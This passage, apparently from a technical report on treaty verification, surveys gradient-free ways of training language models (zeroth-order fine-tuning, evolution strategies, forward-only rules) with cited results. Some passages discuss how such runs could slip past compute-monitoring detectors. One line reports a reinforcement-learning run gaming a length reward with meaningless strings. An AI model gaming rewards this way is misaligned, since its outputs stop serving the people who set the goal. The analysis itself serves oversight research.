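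The explanation relies on the model already being nearly able to do the task. MeZO works only with a prompt that turns the task into completing a sentence, which the model learned to do in pretraining. For example, the prompt might add "It was" to the end of a film review, and the model then chooses between "great" and "terrible". Backpropagation can fine-tune a model without such a prompt. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024) treats MeZO's dependence on prompts and the large number of steps it needs as its main weaknesses.

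### LOZO and low-rank perturbations

A language model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices, and the gradient has a matrix of the same shape for each one. During fine-tuning, these gradient matrices have low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for nearly all of their content. MeZO's random perturbations have no such structure, so most of their magnitude lies in patterns that the gradient lacks.

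Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures*, replace each random matrix with the product UVᵀ of two thin ones. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights and a rank of 2, U and V each have 2,048 rows and 2 columns, so the program draws 8,192 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. The estimator becomes

ĝ = [L(X + εUVᵀ) − L(X − εUVᵀ)] / (2ε) × UVᵀ/r

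where X is the weight matrix and r is now the chosen rank. Dividing by r keeps the average equal to the exact gradient.

LOZO draws a new U at every step but keeps the same V for 50 or 100 steps. Each step gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, so matching one step of backpropagation takes many steps. With V fixed, successive estimates cover the same small set of patterns and their errors partly cancel.

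The table gives Chen and colleagues' scores for OPT-13B on six of the eleven tasks. The SQuAD score measures overlap with the right answer, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

| Task | No fine-tuning | MeZO | LOZO | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 58.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 79.0 |
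| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 59.0 | 68.1 | 71.9 | 76.9 |
| MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | 46.9 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 71.1 |
| CB (whether a writer believes a claim) | 46.4 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 84.1 |

LOZO beat MeZO on nine of the eleven tasks, by up to four points. On one task with a 66-billion-weight model, it reached the same training loss as MeZO in half the time. It narrowed the largest gaps to backpropagation, but was still 14.5 points behind on CB.

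### Accuracy and steps in 2026

Most experiments in 2026 still use OPT or models with about 8 billion weights. *ZO2* (2025) moves idle parts of the model into the host computer's memory and compares memory use on a single chip for models of up to 175 billion weights. According to *GRZO* (2026), one run fine-tuning Llama3-8B or OPT-13B on a single task takes four to eight hours on eight chips. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) still lists noisy updates and slow convergence as the central problems, and proposes learning which directions to perturb instead of drawing them at random.

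The strongest recent result is from Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*. They ask how to divide a fixed number of forward passes, and find that a few accurate updates work better than many noisy ones. Their method averages 160 random directions per update and measures each on 128 examples, in eight groups of 16. It also measures the loss at the unperturbed weights, which shows how sharply the loss curves along each direction, and gives less weight to the sharply curved ones. OPT-13B reached 94.5 per cent on SST-2 after 70 updates, or

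70 updates × 8 groups × 2 passes × 160 directions = 179,200 forward passes

On SST-2, backpropagation had reached 92.0 per cent accuracy and MeZO 91.4. Chaubard and colleagues say that MeZO took 100,000 steps and that their method used less computation. However, Malladi and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent with MeZO in 20,000 steps, or 40,000 passes, so the new method may have used more than four times as much computation as MeZO. SST-2 is also an easy test, since even MeZO nearly matched backpropagation on it.

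The number of weight updates matters as much to a verifier as accuracy does. Two runs can achieve similar results on the same task when one updates the weights 20,000 times and the other only 70 times, with more than 2,500 forward passes between updates. A detector that looks for frequent updates would find little in the second run.

### The dispute over whether it is worth using

Panchal and colleagues argue that the enthusiasm for zeroth-order methods comes from comparing them with the wrong baseline. Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's outputs. With checkpointing, developers store only some of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves much of the memory and adds a modest amount of computation. MeZO's reported memory savings are relative to backpropagation without checkpointing.

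Panchal and colleagues compared sixteen methods on language and vision tasks, with models of up to 13 billion weights. By default they trained only a very small LoRA add-on, which should favour zeroth-order methods by keeping d low. At similar memory use, checkpointed backpropagation was 4.5 to 31.1 per cent more accurate than the methods without a backward pass, converged 21 to 35 per cent faster, and took between a third and a quarter of the computation. They also doubt that zeroth-order methods are useful when developers have no access to gradients. Someone who can change a model's weights and read its loss can usually run backpropagation too.

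Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) reply to this kind of scepticism in *Position*, a paper from the same conference whose subtitle calls zeroth-order optimization "underexplored, not underpowered". They accept that noise grows with the number of weights, but attribute this to perturbing every weight independently and recommend searching a small subspace, as LOZO does. They also argue that researchers have neglected practical advantages. Chips that share random seeds can combine their work by exchanging one number per perturbation instead of a whole gradient. A run made of forward passes could also use the fast software that companies have built to serve chatbots.

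These advantages are mostly proposals for systems not yet built, and some of the evidence in the position paper supports the sceptics. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using four zeroth-order methods with and without prompts that matched the task to pretraining. Without the prompts, most methods lost a lot of accuracy, and their ranking changed. They conclude that published results may partly reflect how easy the prompts made the tasks. They also reviewed ten recent papers and found that none did all three of the following: control noise, count the computation this required, and compare the result with a method that uses exact slopes along random directions. That comparison would show whether a failure was due to the task or to the estimator.

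Both papers discuss whether developers with a free choice should use these methods. The sceptics have the stronger case, since few people would pay three or four times as much for a less accurate model. An operator breaking an agreement might accept the extra cost if it made detection less likely. The lower accuracy would be a greater obstacle, especially when teaching a model something it could not already nearly do.

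### Pretraining

Malladi and Gao (2023) warned in *MeZO*, a plain-language account of their method, that it would probably not work for training a model from scratch, and later experiments support them. *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models* (Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues), the first study of the question, used small models. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 Small, which has 125 million weights. Its method, KronZO, builds each large random matrix from two small ones without restricting it to low rank. KronZO tests 33 random directions at each step and keeps the best.

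After 10,000 steps, the loss had fallen from 11 to 6.95, compared with 3.50 for backpropagation. A loss of 3.50 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 33, while 6.95 means about 1 in 1,000. Each step also took 25 times as long. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, KronZO reached a loss of 8.21 and backpropagation reached 2.85.

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, published in November 2026, found much the same with a MeZO-style method on a model with 355 million weights. The loss stuck near 8.5, while backpropagation brought it below 3.0. They attribute the failure to the direction of the estimates. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, and for a single two-point estimate its typical size is

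√(2 / (πd))

or about 0.00004 for this model.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same formula gives a cosine about six times smaller for OPT-13B, which MeZO fine-tuned successfully. Allaire and colleagues point to a difference in the gradients. In their measurements on GPT-2, the gradient collapsed into a few patterns during fine-tuning but spread out during pretraining, until the effective number of patterns was about 30 per cent of a layer's width. Pretraining therefore lacks the simple structure that lets fine-tuning tolerate so much noise. LOZO, which depends most on that structure, did slightly worse than MeZO in their pretraining test.

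More computation can reduce the noise, but the amount needed per step for an estimate of fixed quality grows with the square of the model's size. In *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026), Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré note that such an estimate needs a number of directions proportional to the number of weights, and that each forward pass also takes more computation as the model grows. They reduce the computation by dividing a model into parts that train separately, each with its own loss. With 8.44 million weights and about 150 GPU-hours, two separate halves reached a loss of 1.76 per byte of text, against 2.00 for the best undivided model. Zeroth-order pretraining works at this scale, but the model is about 1,500 times smaller than OPT-13B. *EA4LLM* (2025) describes pretraining experiments that use an evolution strategy on models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

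Ma and colleagues give forward passes a more limited role in pretraining. In their method, one machine computes exact gradients by backpropagation. Other chips, which would otherwise sit idle between users' requests, run forward passes to estimate how sharply the loss curves for each weight, and the training machine uses these estimates to set each weight's step size. The estimates are also noisy, but an error changes only the size of a weight's step, not its direction. A model with 770 million weights reached the target loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5, using 1,024 extra forward passes per step. Ma and colleagues emulated the idle chips on the training machine, so they have not shown the saving on a real chatbot service. In this arrangement, the serving chips would contribute to a training run without performing backward passes, although the run would still need backward passes elsewhere.

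## Evolution strategies for large models

An evolution strategy tests a population of random directions before each weight update, while most of the methods in the last section test only one. It makes many randomly perturbed copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. It is a zeroth-order method, and MeZO amounts to an evolution strategy with a population of two. The main difference is that researchers mostly apply evolution strategies to tasks in which a model writes out an answer and a program marks it right or wrong, which are tasks researchers usually use reinforcement learning for.

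### One update, step by step

Suppose several chips, or workers, hold identical copies of a model with weights θ. One update takes four steps.

1. Each worker takes a different random seed from a list that all of them share. From the seed it generates a perturbation ε, with one bell-curve random number for each weight, and adds σε to its weights, where σ is the noise size.
2. Each worker runs its perturbed model on the same problems and calculates a score R.
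3. The workers send one another their scores.
4. Each worker regenerates all the perturbations from the shared seeds, multiplies each by a number based on its score, and adds the average to the original weights.

For a population of N, the update is

θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

where α is the step size and

Z_i = (R_i − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

A copy that scored above average has a positive Z, so the weights move towards it. They move away from copies that scored below average.

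The two-weight model from the last section returns 7 when the right answer is 12. Suppose the score is minus the loss, σ is 0.01, and four copies use the perturbations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their losses are 24.60, 24.80, 25.20 and 25.40, which gives Z values of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The weighted average of the perturbations is (0.95, 0.32). This is exactly the downhill direction, since the gradient was (−30, −10). With α = 0.1, the weights become 2.095 and 1.032, and the loss falls from 25 to about 22. The direction is exact only because the four copies cover every combination of signs, which no practical population could do for a model with billions of weights.

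The workers exchange very little data. With a population of 30, they share 30 scores, which take up 120 bytes at four bytes each. The gradient in the earlier example with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes per step. Even a million scores take up about 4 megabytes. The exchange is this small only if every worker rebuilds the update itself. Some programs instead calculate the new weights in one place and copy them to the other workers.

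### Thirty copies of a language model

Ingo Rechenberg's 1965 evolution strategy compared a parent with a single offspring and kept the better one. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues scaled the idea to neural networks that play video games and control simulated bodies, and it performed about as well as reinforcement learning. Later accounts disagree about whether they needed 1,440 or 10,000 copies of the network. Until 2025, researchers had applied the method to networks of at most a few million weights, and many assumed that a language model with billions would need impossibly many copies.

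*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, September 2025) reported the first successful use of an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. It used a population of 30 perturbed models. To save memory, each worker adds and removes the noise in place, as MeZO does, but one layer at a time. The perturbed models always choose their most likely next token, so differences in score come only from the weights.

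The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In both, the model writes answers, a checker scores them, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. PPO trains a second model to predict how well an answer should score, while GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

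| Model | No fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
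| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used one group of settings for every evolution strategy run, so the comparison should, if anything, favour reinforcement learning. In most cases the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth as many examples as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

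They also trained Qwen 2.5 7B to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless it had a penalty for drifting from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't produce them, even without the penalty. Its results also varied much less between runs.

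This was strong evidence that evolution strategies work on large models, but the comparison with reinforcement learning relied heavily on one type of puzzle. Later studies on school mathematics found a much smaller difference between the two methods.

### How thirty copies can steer billions of weights

By the usual calculation, 30 random directions are far too few to estimate a gradient with 7 billion entries. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning with evolution strategies works anyway. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring every perturbed copy of the model on the same 800 puzzles. Early in the run, many copies did better than the unperturbed parent model. Later, virtually every copy did worse than the parent at each update, yet the parent kept improving.

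When a perturbation consists of 7 billion random numbers, the large and small ones even out, so every perturbation has nearly the same length. With σ = 0.001, the length is 0.001 × √(7 billion), or about 84. Once the model is partly trained, moving that far in a random direction makes it worse by roughly the same amount each time. The differences between the scores partly reflect whether a perturbation pointed slightly towards improvement. The Z values depend only on these differences, so it doesn't matter that all the copies are worse than the parent.

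The update also moves the weights a much shorter distance than each perturbation did. The average of 30 unrelated perturbations is about √30 times shorter than one of them, and Dailey and colleagues set α to half of σ, so the update is about 11 times shorter. In their model, the damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update suffers about 1/120 of the damage. If the copies scored 12 points below the parent on average, the update would lose only 0.1 points to curvature, which a small gain in the right direction could outweigh.

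For every unit that the weights move along the gradient, they still move about √(7 billion / 30), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions. A larger population reduces this irrelevant movement but leaves the useful movement unchanged. In the Sudoku experiments, the improvement per update stopped growing at a population of about 30, because the irrelevant movement was doing little harm by then.

Dailey and colleagues also tried reducing σ to 0.0001 and 0.00025. More copies beat the parent, but the parent learned more slowly. The number of puzzles a model solves changes irregularly when its weights change slightly, and with small perturbations these irregular changes hid the differences that mattered. In another test, they moved the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 copies and ignored the rest. This worked, but not as well as the weighted average.

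### Making the copies cheap to run

Plain evolution strategies use GPUs inefficiently. A chatbot service can fetch the weights once for many users, but when each answer comes from a differently perturbed model, each needs its own weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, calculate that arithmetic intensity then can't exceed 1, whatever the population size. Earlier researchers worked around this by using few perturbed copies and giving each copy hundreds of questions.

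Their method, EGGROLL, uses perturbations with a simple structure. As in LOZO, each perturbation of a weight matrix M is the product of two thin matrices. The thinnest possible version has rank one, E = abᵀ, where a and b are single columns of random numbers. If u is the input to a layer, the perturbed layer calculates

(M + σabᵀ)u = Mu + σa(bᵀu)

The first term uses the original weights, so the chip can calculate it for all the copies in one large multiplication. In the second term, bᵀu is a single number that multiplies the column a.

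With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91 per cent of the throughput of pure batch inference, so a chip used for training can do almost as much forward-pass work as one that only serves users. At large population sizes, training a model with billions of weights was about a hundred times faster than with plain evolution strategies. The updates don't have to be low-rank, because adding thousands of different rank-one matrices can produce a matrix without that structure. The population was large enough for this in all the main experiments.

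EGGROLL can therefore give every answer its own perturbation. On Countdown, one GPU generated 1,024 answers in parallel with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO, because GRPO needs memory for backpropagation. With the same hardware and time, an RWKV-7 model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent accuracy with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. RWKV-7 is a recurrent design that suits large populations because its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. On Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

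The largest model that Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned had 14 billion weights. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, its accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 questions. On questions from another competition, HMMT, its accuracy rose only from 11 to 13 per cent. These tests are small, so a few questions can change the scores a lot.

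### How much noise is safe

Sarkar and colleagues also proved when an evolution strategy follows the true gradient as models grow. Their condition for the noise size is

σ = o(1/√d)

where d is the number of weights. This means that σ√d must shrink towards zero as d grows. A perturbation has a length of about σ√d, so the condition requires the perturbed copies to stay closer and closer to the parent. If σ shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/√d, the average update may keep an error that doesn't disappear. If σ shrinks more slowly, there are smooth functions for which the average update grows without limit. The proof for EGGROLL's low-rank perturbations also needs a limit on how quickly the curvature changes.

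The theorem doesn't give a noise setting for any particular model. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, while successful fine-tuning runs use a σ of 0.001, about 84 times larger. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes a trend as models grow and assumes that the length of the weight vector doesn't grow with them. But practitioners still have to find a good σ by experiment. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average score of small models by 70 to 100 per cent.

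Kaya and Hashemi also examined what EGGROLL loses by using such simple perturbations. For a matrix of m by n weights, they show that the average squared error of the estimated gradient is

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N × |G|²

where G is the exact gradient, r is the rank of the perturbations, and the formula assumes that the score changes in a straight line over short distances. Full random perturbations give the same expression without the last term in the brackets. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank one, that term adds only 0.098 per cent. They did construct a function on which rank-one EGGROLL drifts away from the best solution, but found no sign of this in small blocks of a language model. There, the average update pointed almost the same way as the gradient from backpropagation, with a cosine of about 0.98. Raising the rank to eight gave no consistent improvement in accuracy and made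 each update 12 to 25 per cent slower.

A scoring method that needs less computation helped more. The published EGGROLL program tests each direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. Kaya and Hashemi test it once and compare the score with the average score of the other copies. Using the saved computation to double the number of directions halved the error of each update but made no clear difference to performance in 13 of 14 settings, which fits the finding that larger populations eventually stop helping. Using it to make more updates in the same time improved performance in 11 of the 14. In the largest test, a model with 14 billion weights received about 523 updates instead of 200 in 29 hours on two H100s, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 44.7 to 52.8 per cent.

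### Pretraining without gradients

Zeroth-order methods that test only a few directions do badly at pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues tried pretraining with very large populations. Their model, EGG, stores its weights as 8-bit integers and has no activation functions, which normally let a network represent nonlinear relationships. Instead, it gets its nonlinearity from the clipping of 8-bit numbers that grow too large. Ordinary backpropagation doesn't suit such a model because integer operations have no useful gradients.

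EGG has six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and learned to predict the next byte in a mixed collection of text. Sarkar and colleagues varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while using 16 text sequences per update. The best version reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text, and a Transformer of the same depth and width that they trained by backpropagation reached 3.58. EGG typically gave the correct next byte about a 1 in 10.6 chance, and the Transformer gave it about 1 in 12.

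The result shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model from scratch without backward passes, even when the model is unsuitable for backpropagation. It doesn't show that evolution strategies are better at pretraining. The baseline was a different kind of model, with ordinary 32-bit weights, and it was trained with plain gradient descent, although developers normally pretrain Transformers with Adam or a similar optimizer. Limiting both methods to 16 sequences per update also favours the evolution strategy, which can use more computation on the same text by testing more perturbations. The run with the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline, enough to train a larger Transformer on far more text.

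Both models also performed poorly. A Transformer of this shape has roughly 5 million weights. The 125-million-weight GPT-2 model that Allaire and colleagues trained by backpropagation reached roughly 1.3 bits per byte, assuming about four bytes per token. The texts and model sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but EGG was clearly far from a useful language model.

EGG learned much less with a population of 2, which is similar to MeZO, than with larger populations. This fits Allaire and colleagues' finding that pretraining gradients lack simple structure. If the computation per update grows with the square of the model's size, as Chaubard and colleagues' reasoning implies, a model with 5 billion weights would need a million times as much computation per update as one with 5 million. *EA4LLM* reports larger experiments, but nobody appears to have produced a competitive large language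 model this way.

Whole-number weights are less of an obstacle in fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 model to 8-bit whole numbers, after which it could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems they gave it. They then used EGGROLL to train the converted model to imitate the original, and it could solve some of the problems again.

### Against reinforcement learning on other tasks

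*DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using five base models. Plain evolution strategies reached an average accuracy of 72.07 per cent and GRPO reached 73.26. The paper's own version of evolution strategies, which gives more weight to difficult problems and repeats some of them, reached 73.53. It also took less time and GPU memory than GRPO with LoRA, even though it trained all the weights. Evolution strategies were competitive with reinforcement learning on this test, but did not have the large lead they had on Countdown.

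The more consistent difference appears when a model can make several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one model always solves 60 out of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, while another has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first solves more problems with one attempt at each, but with 16 attempts it still solves 60, while the second solves nearly all 100.

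In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured this solution coverage on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the widest range of any study of evolution strategies for language models. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning usually did better with one attempt per problem, the two methods were equal at about two attempts, and evolution strategies did better with more. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's answers on the approaches that already work best, so the model can lose less common approaches that would have solved other problems. Given enough attempts, some models did worse after reinforcement learning than before it.

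Hayes and colleagues also counted how many problems a 7-billion-weight model gained or lost the ability to solve after training, across three mathematics tests. With the evolution strategy, the model gained 84 problems and lost 24, while with reinforcement learning it gained 52 and lost 106. For these harder tests, they compared their models with reinforcement learning models released by other groups, so the two sets of models may not have been trained with the same data or amount of computation.

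Hayes and Qiu both work at Cognizant AI Lab, but a separate group found the same pattern. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with an evolution strategy using equal amounts of computation. On average, GRPO improved the models more when they had one attempt, and the evolution strategy did better with 16 and 32. When the models trained on GSM8K, GRPO left them worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. A developer who wants a model to search for solutions to hard problems could have a good reason to choose an evolution strategy, so a verifier might find one in a laboratory that isn't trying to hide anything.

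Evolution strategies can also train a model on goals that are hard to express in a form backpropagation can use. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and then, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies together. They measured how well the model's claims distinguished the questions it got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 0 means not at all and about 1 is moderate. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights improved from 0.29 to 1.02.

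Researchers disagree about whether evolution strategies damage a model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that they do, and criticises Qiu and colleagues for not checking how models degrade as training continues. This is plausible because the weights move so much in irrelevant ways. Ba and colleagues tested this explanation and found that a small share of the changes, the largest ones, accounted for the improvement on the task, while most of the movement had little effect. In their experiments, models largely kept their other abilities when the training settings were suitable. They think the earlier damage came from training too long on small sets of examples. Hayes and colleagues' counts of lost problems also suggest that the damage isn't inevitable, although they tested only mathematics.

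### What each improvement costs

An evolution strategy skips the backward pass but generates many more answers. To give both methods the same amount of computation, Ba and colleagues allowed the evolution strategy 32 perturbed models for every 8 answers per problem that GRPO generated. This four-to-one ratio is about what one would expect, because GRPO uses one unit of computation to generate an answer and about three more to train on it, while an evolution strategy only generates it.

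Dailey and colleagues used 12 million answers to teach a model to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, scoring 30 copies on 800 puzzles at each of 500 updates. They used all 800 puzzles every time to make the effect they were studying easier to see, so a developer could probably manage with fewer. Larger models don't seem to need larger populations for fine-tuning. Ba and colleagues found that the required population fell as the model grew, although each copy takes more compute to run.

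These runs are small by the standards of the proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an H100 would need about 2,700 hours to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty would start to require approval and monitoring. Kaya and Hashemi's run on a 14-billion-weight model used about 58 GPU-hours. The largest run that Sarkar and colleagues describe used 128 GPUs to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights. They give its length as 12 hours in one place and 24 in another, so it used 1,536 or 3,072 GPU-hours. If the chips were about as fast as H100s, the run was close to the 10²² FLOP threshold and well below the draft's limit on further training of an existing model.

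## Forward-only and layer-by-layer learning rules

Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies learn from a few scores for the whole model. Backpropagation learns more from each example because it gives every layer an error signal, which shows how the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs changed slightly. Forward-only learning rules replace the backward pass through the whole network with extra forward passes or with errors computed layer by layer. Their inventors mostly wanted to explain how brains learn, let layers learn in parallel, or train on optical and analogue hardware that can't run a backward pass. Most of these rules have worked well only on small problems. The exception is a family that trains blocks of layers on separate losses and has pretrained language models with 2 billion weights almost as well as backpropagation.

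The rules are easiest to compare on a toy network with two layers of one weight each. The first layer multiplies the input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. If a is 2, b is 1 and the input is 3, the hidden value between the layers is 6 and so is the output. The right answer is 12, so the squared-error loss is 36.

Backpropagation starts with the slope of the loss at the output, 2 × (6 − 12) = −12. Multiplying this by b gives the first layer's error signal, which is also −12. Each weight's gradient is its layer's error signal times its layer's input, so it is −12 × 6 = −72 for b and −12 × 3 = −36 for a. The first layer can't learn until the rest of the network has run, and its error signal depends on the weight above it.

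### Forward gradients

Baydin and colleagues proposed the forward gradient in 2022. The program draws a random direction v, as the two-point estimator does, but runs the model only once. Alongside each value in the forward pass, it computes how fast that value would change if the weights moved along v. At the end it has the loss and the exact slope d in that direction, and it estimates the gradient as

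ĝ = d × v

In the toy network, let v be (1, −1) for the weights a and b. The hidden value changes at a rate of 1 × 3 = 3, the output at 1 × 3 − 1 × 6 = −3, and the loss at −12 × −3 = 36. Multiplying 36 by v gives a gradient estimate of (36, −36), which has the wrong sign for a. With v = (1, 1) the estimate is (−108, −108), and the average of the two estimates is the exact gradient, (−36, −72).

The forward gradient uses the exact slope along a random direction, so its noise grows with the number of weights, as in zeroth-order fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues therefore treat it as a rough upper bound on what standard zeroth-order estimates can achieve.

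Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, reduce the noise by estimating gradients for fewer weights. A language model's last layer, the head, turns internal numbers into a score for each possible token, and a short formula gives its exact gradient. They use forward gradients only for the layers below it, called the trunk. They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on 119 million tokens of Wikipedia text. It has 16 million weights, 80 per cent of them in the head. The table gives the model's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model, so lower is better.

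| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Counting which tokens follow which, with no neural network | 198 |
| Exact head, forward gradients for the trunk, small trunk steps | 387 |
| Exact head, random trunk left untrained | 668 |
| Exact head, forward gradients for the trunk, normal steps | 1,733 |
| Forward gradients for all weights | 2,885 |

Training the trunk with normal step sizes gave worse results than leaving it random. Qin and Huang think this is because the Adam optimizer takes full-sized steps even when the estimate for a weight is almost all noise. Cutting the trunk's steps to 3 per cent of normal fixed this, but the model still predicted text less well than a table of token pairs. Forward gradients have come close to backpropagation only on much easier problems, such as Adult, a small data set about people's incomes, where the split method scored 82.5 per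 cent and backpropagation 84.2.

*Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) hypothesizes that using slopes along random directions within one layer at a time would keep errors from building up across the network. This method requires each layer to have its own objective.

### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) gives every layer the task of telling good examples from bad ones. For instance, a good example might be a picture with its correct label attached, and a bad one the same picture with a wrong label. The layer's goodness, G, is usually the sum of the squares of its outputs. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for each layer as

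loss = −log σ(G_good − T) − log σ(T − G_bad)

where T is a threshold and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The layer changes its weights to raise the goodness of good examples and lower that of bad ones.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1, and T is 3. A good input of 2 gives an output of 2 and a goodness of 4, and the slope of the loss is −2.15. A bad input of 1 gives a goodness of 1 and a slope of 0.24. The slopes add up to −1.91, so training raises the weight. This calculation uses only the layer's own inputs and outputs.

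The Forward-Forward algorithm is named for its two forward passes, one on good data and one on bad, which replace the forward and backward passes of backpropagation. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as fitting a series of networks with one hidden layer each. Some later versions don't need bad data.

*Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) was the first paper to apply a method of this kind to ImageNet, a test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network got 51.6 per cent right, while networks trained with backpropagation commonly reach 70 per cent or more.

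The results on language are much worse. Wu and colleagues trained Transformers of five sizes from scratch. With 7 million weights, the perplexity was 138 for backpropagation and 516 for Forward-Forward. With 124 million weights, it was 28 for backpropagation and 258 for Forward-Forward, which had done slightly better with 51 million.

They give two reasons for this. First, all the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing while it adapts to them. Second, deeper layers come to represent different inputs in nearly the same way, so they receive nearly the same correction for every example. Backpropagation avoids the second problem because it derives each correction from the error on that example.

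Wu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when its layers are isolated. They divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let error signals flow only within each block. The network reached 53 per cent accuracy when every layer was separate, 76 per cent with two blocks of six layers, and 79 per cent with one block of twelve. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86 per cent, so most of the 33-point gap came from isolating the layers and the rest from using goodness as the objective.

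### Direct feedback alignment

Arild Nøkland's direct feedback alignment (2016) sends the error at the output straight to every layer through fixed random weights. The error signal for layer l is

δ_l = (B_l × δ_output) ⊙ s_l

where B_l is a random matrix that never changes, s_l is the slope of the layer's activation function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient is again the error signal times the layer's input. Backpropagation uses the same formula, except that it takes the error from the layer above and multiplies it by that layer's actual weights.

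In the toy network, backpropagation multiplied −12 by b. If a random number of 0.5 replaces b, the first layer's error signal is −6 and its gradient is −18, which has the right sign. If the random number is −0.5, the sign is wrong, but the network can still learn because the other weights adapt to the random ones. Every change to a is proportional to the random number, and every change to b is proportional to the hidden value, and so to a. If both weights start near zero, b therefore takes the same sign as the random number, and the error signal then has the right sign.

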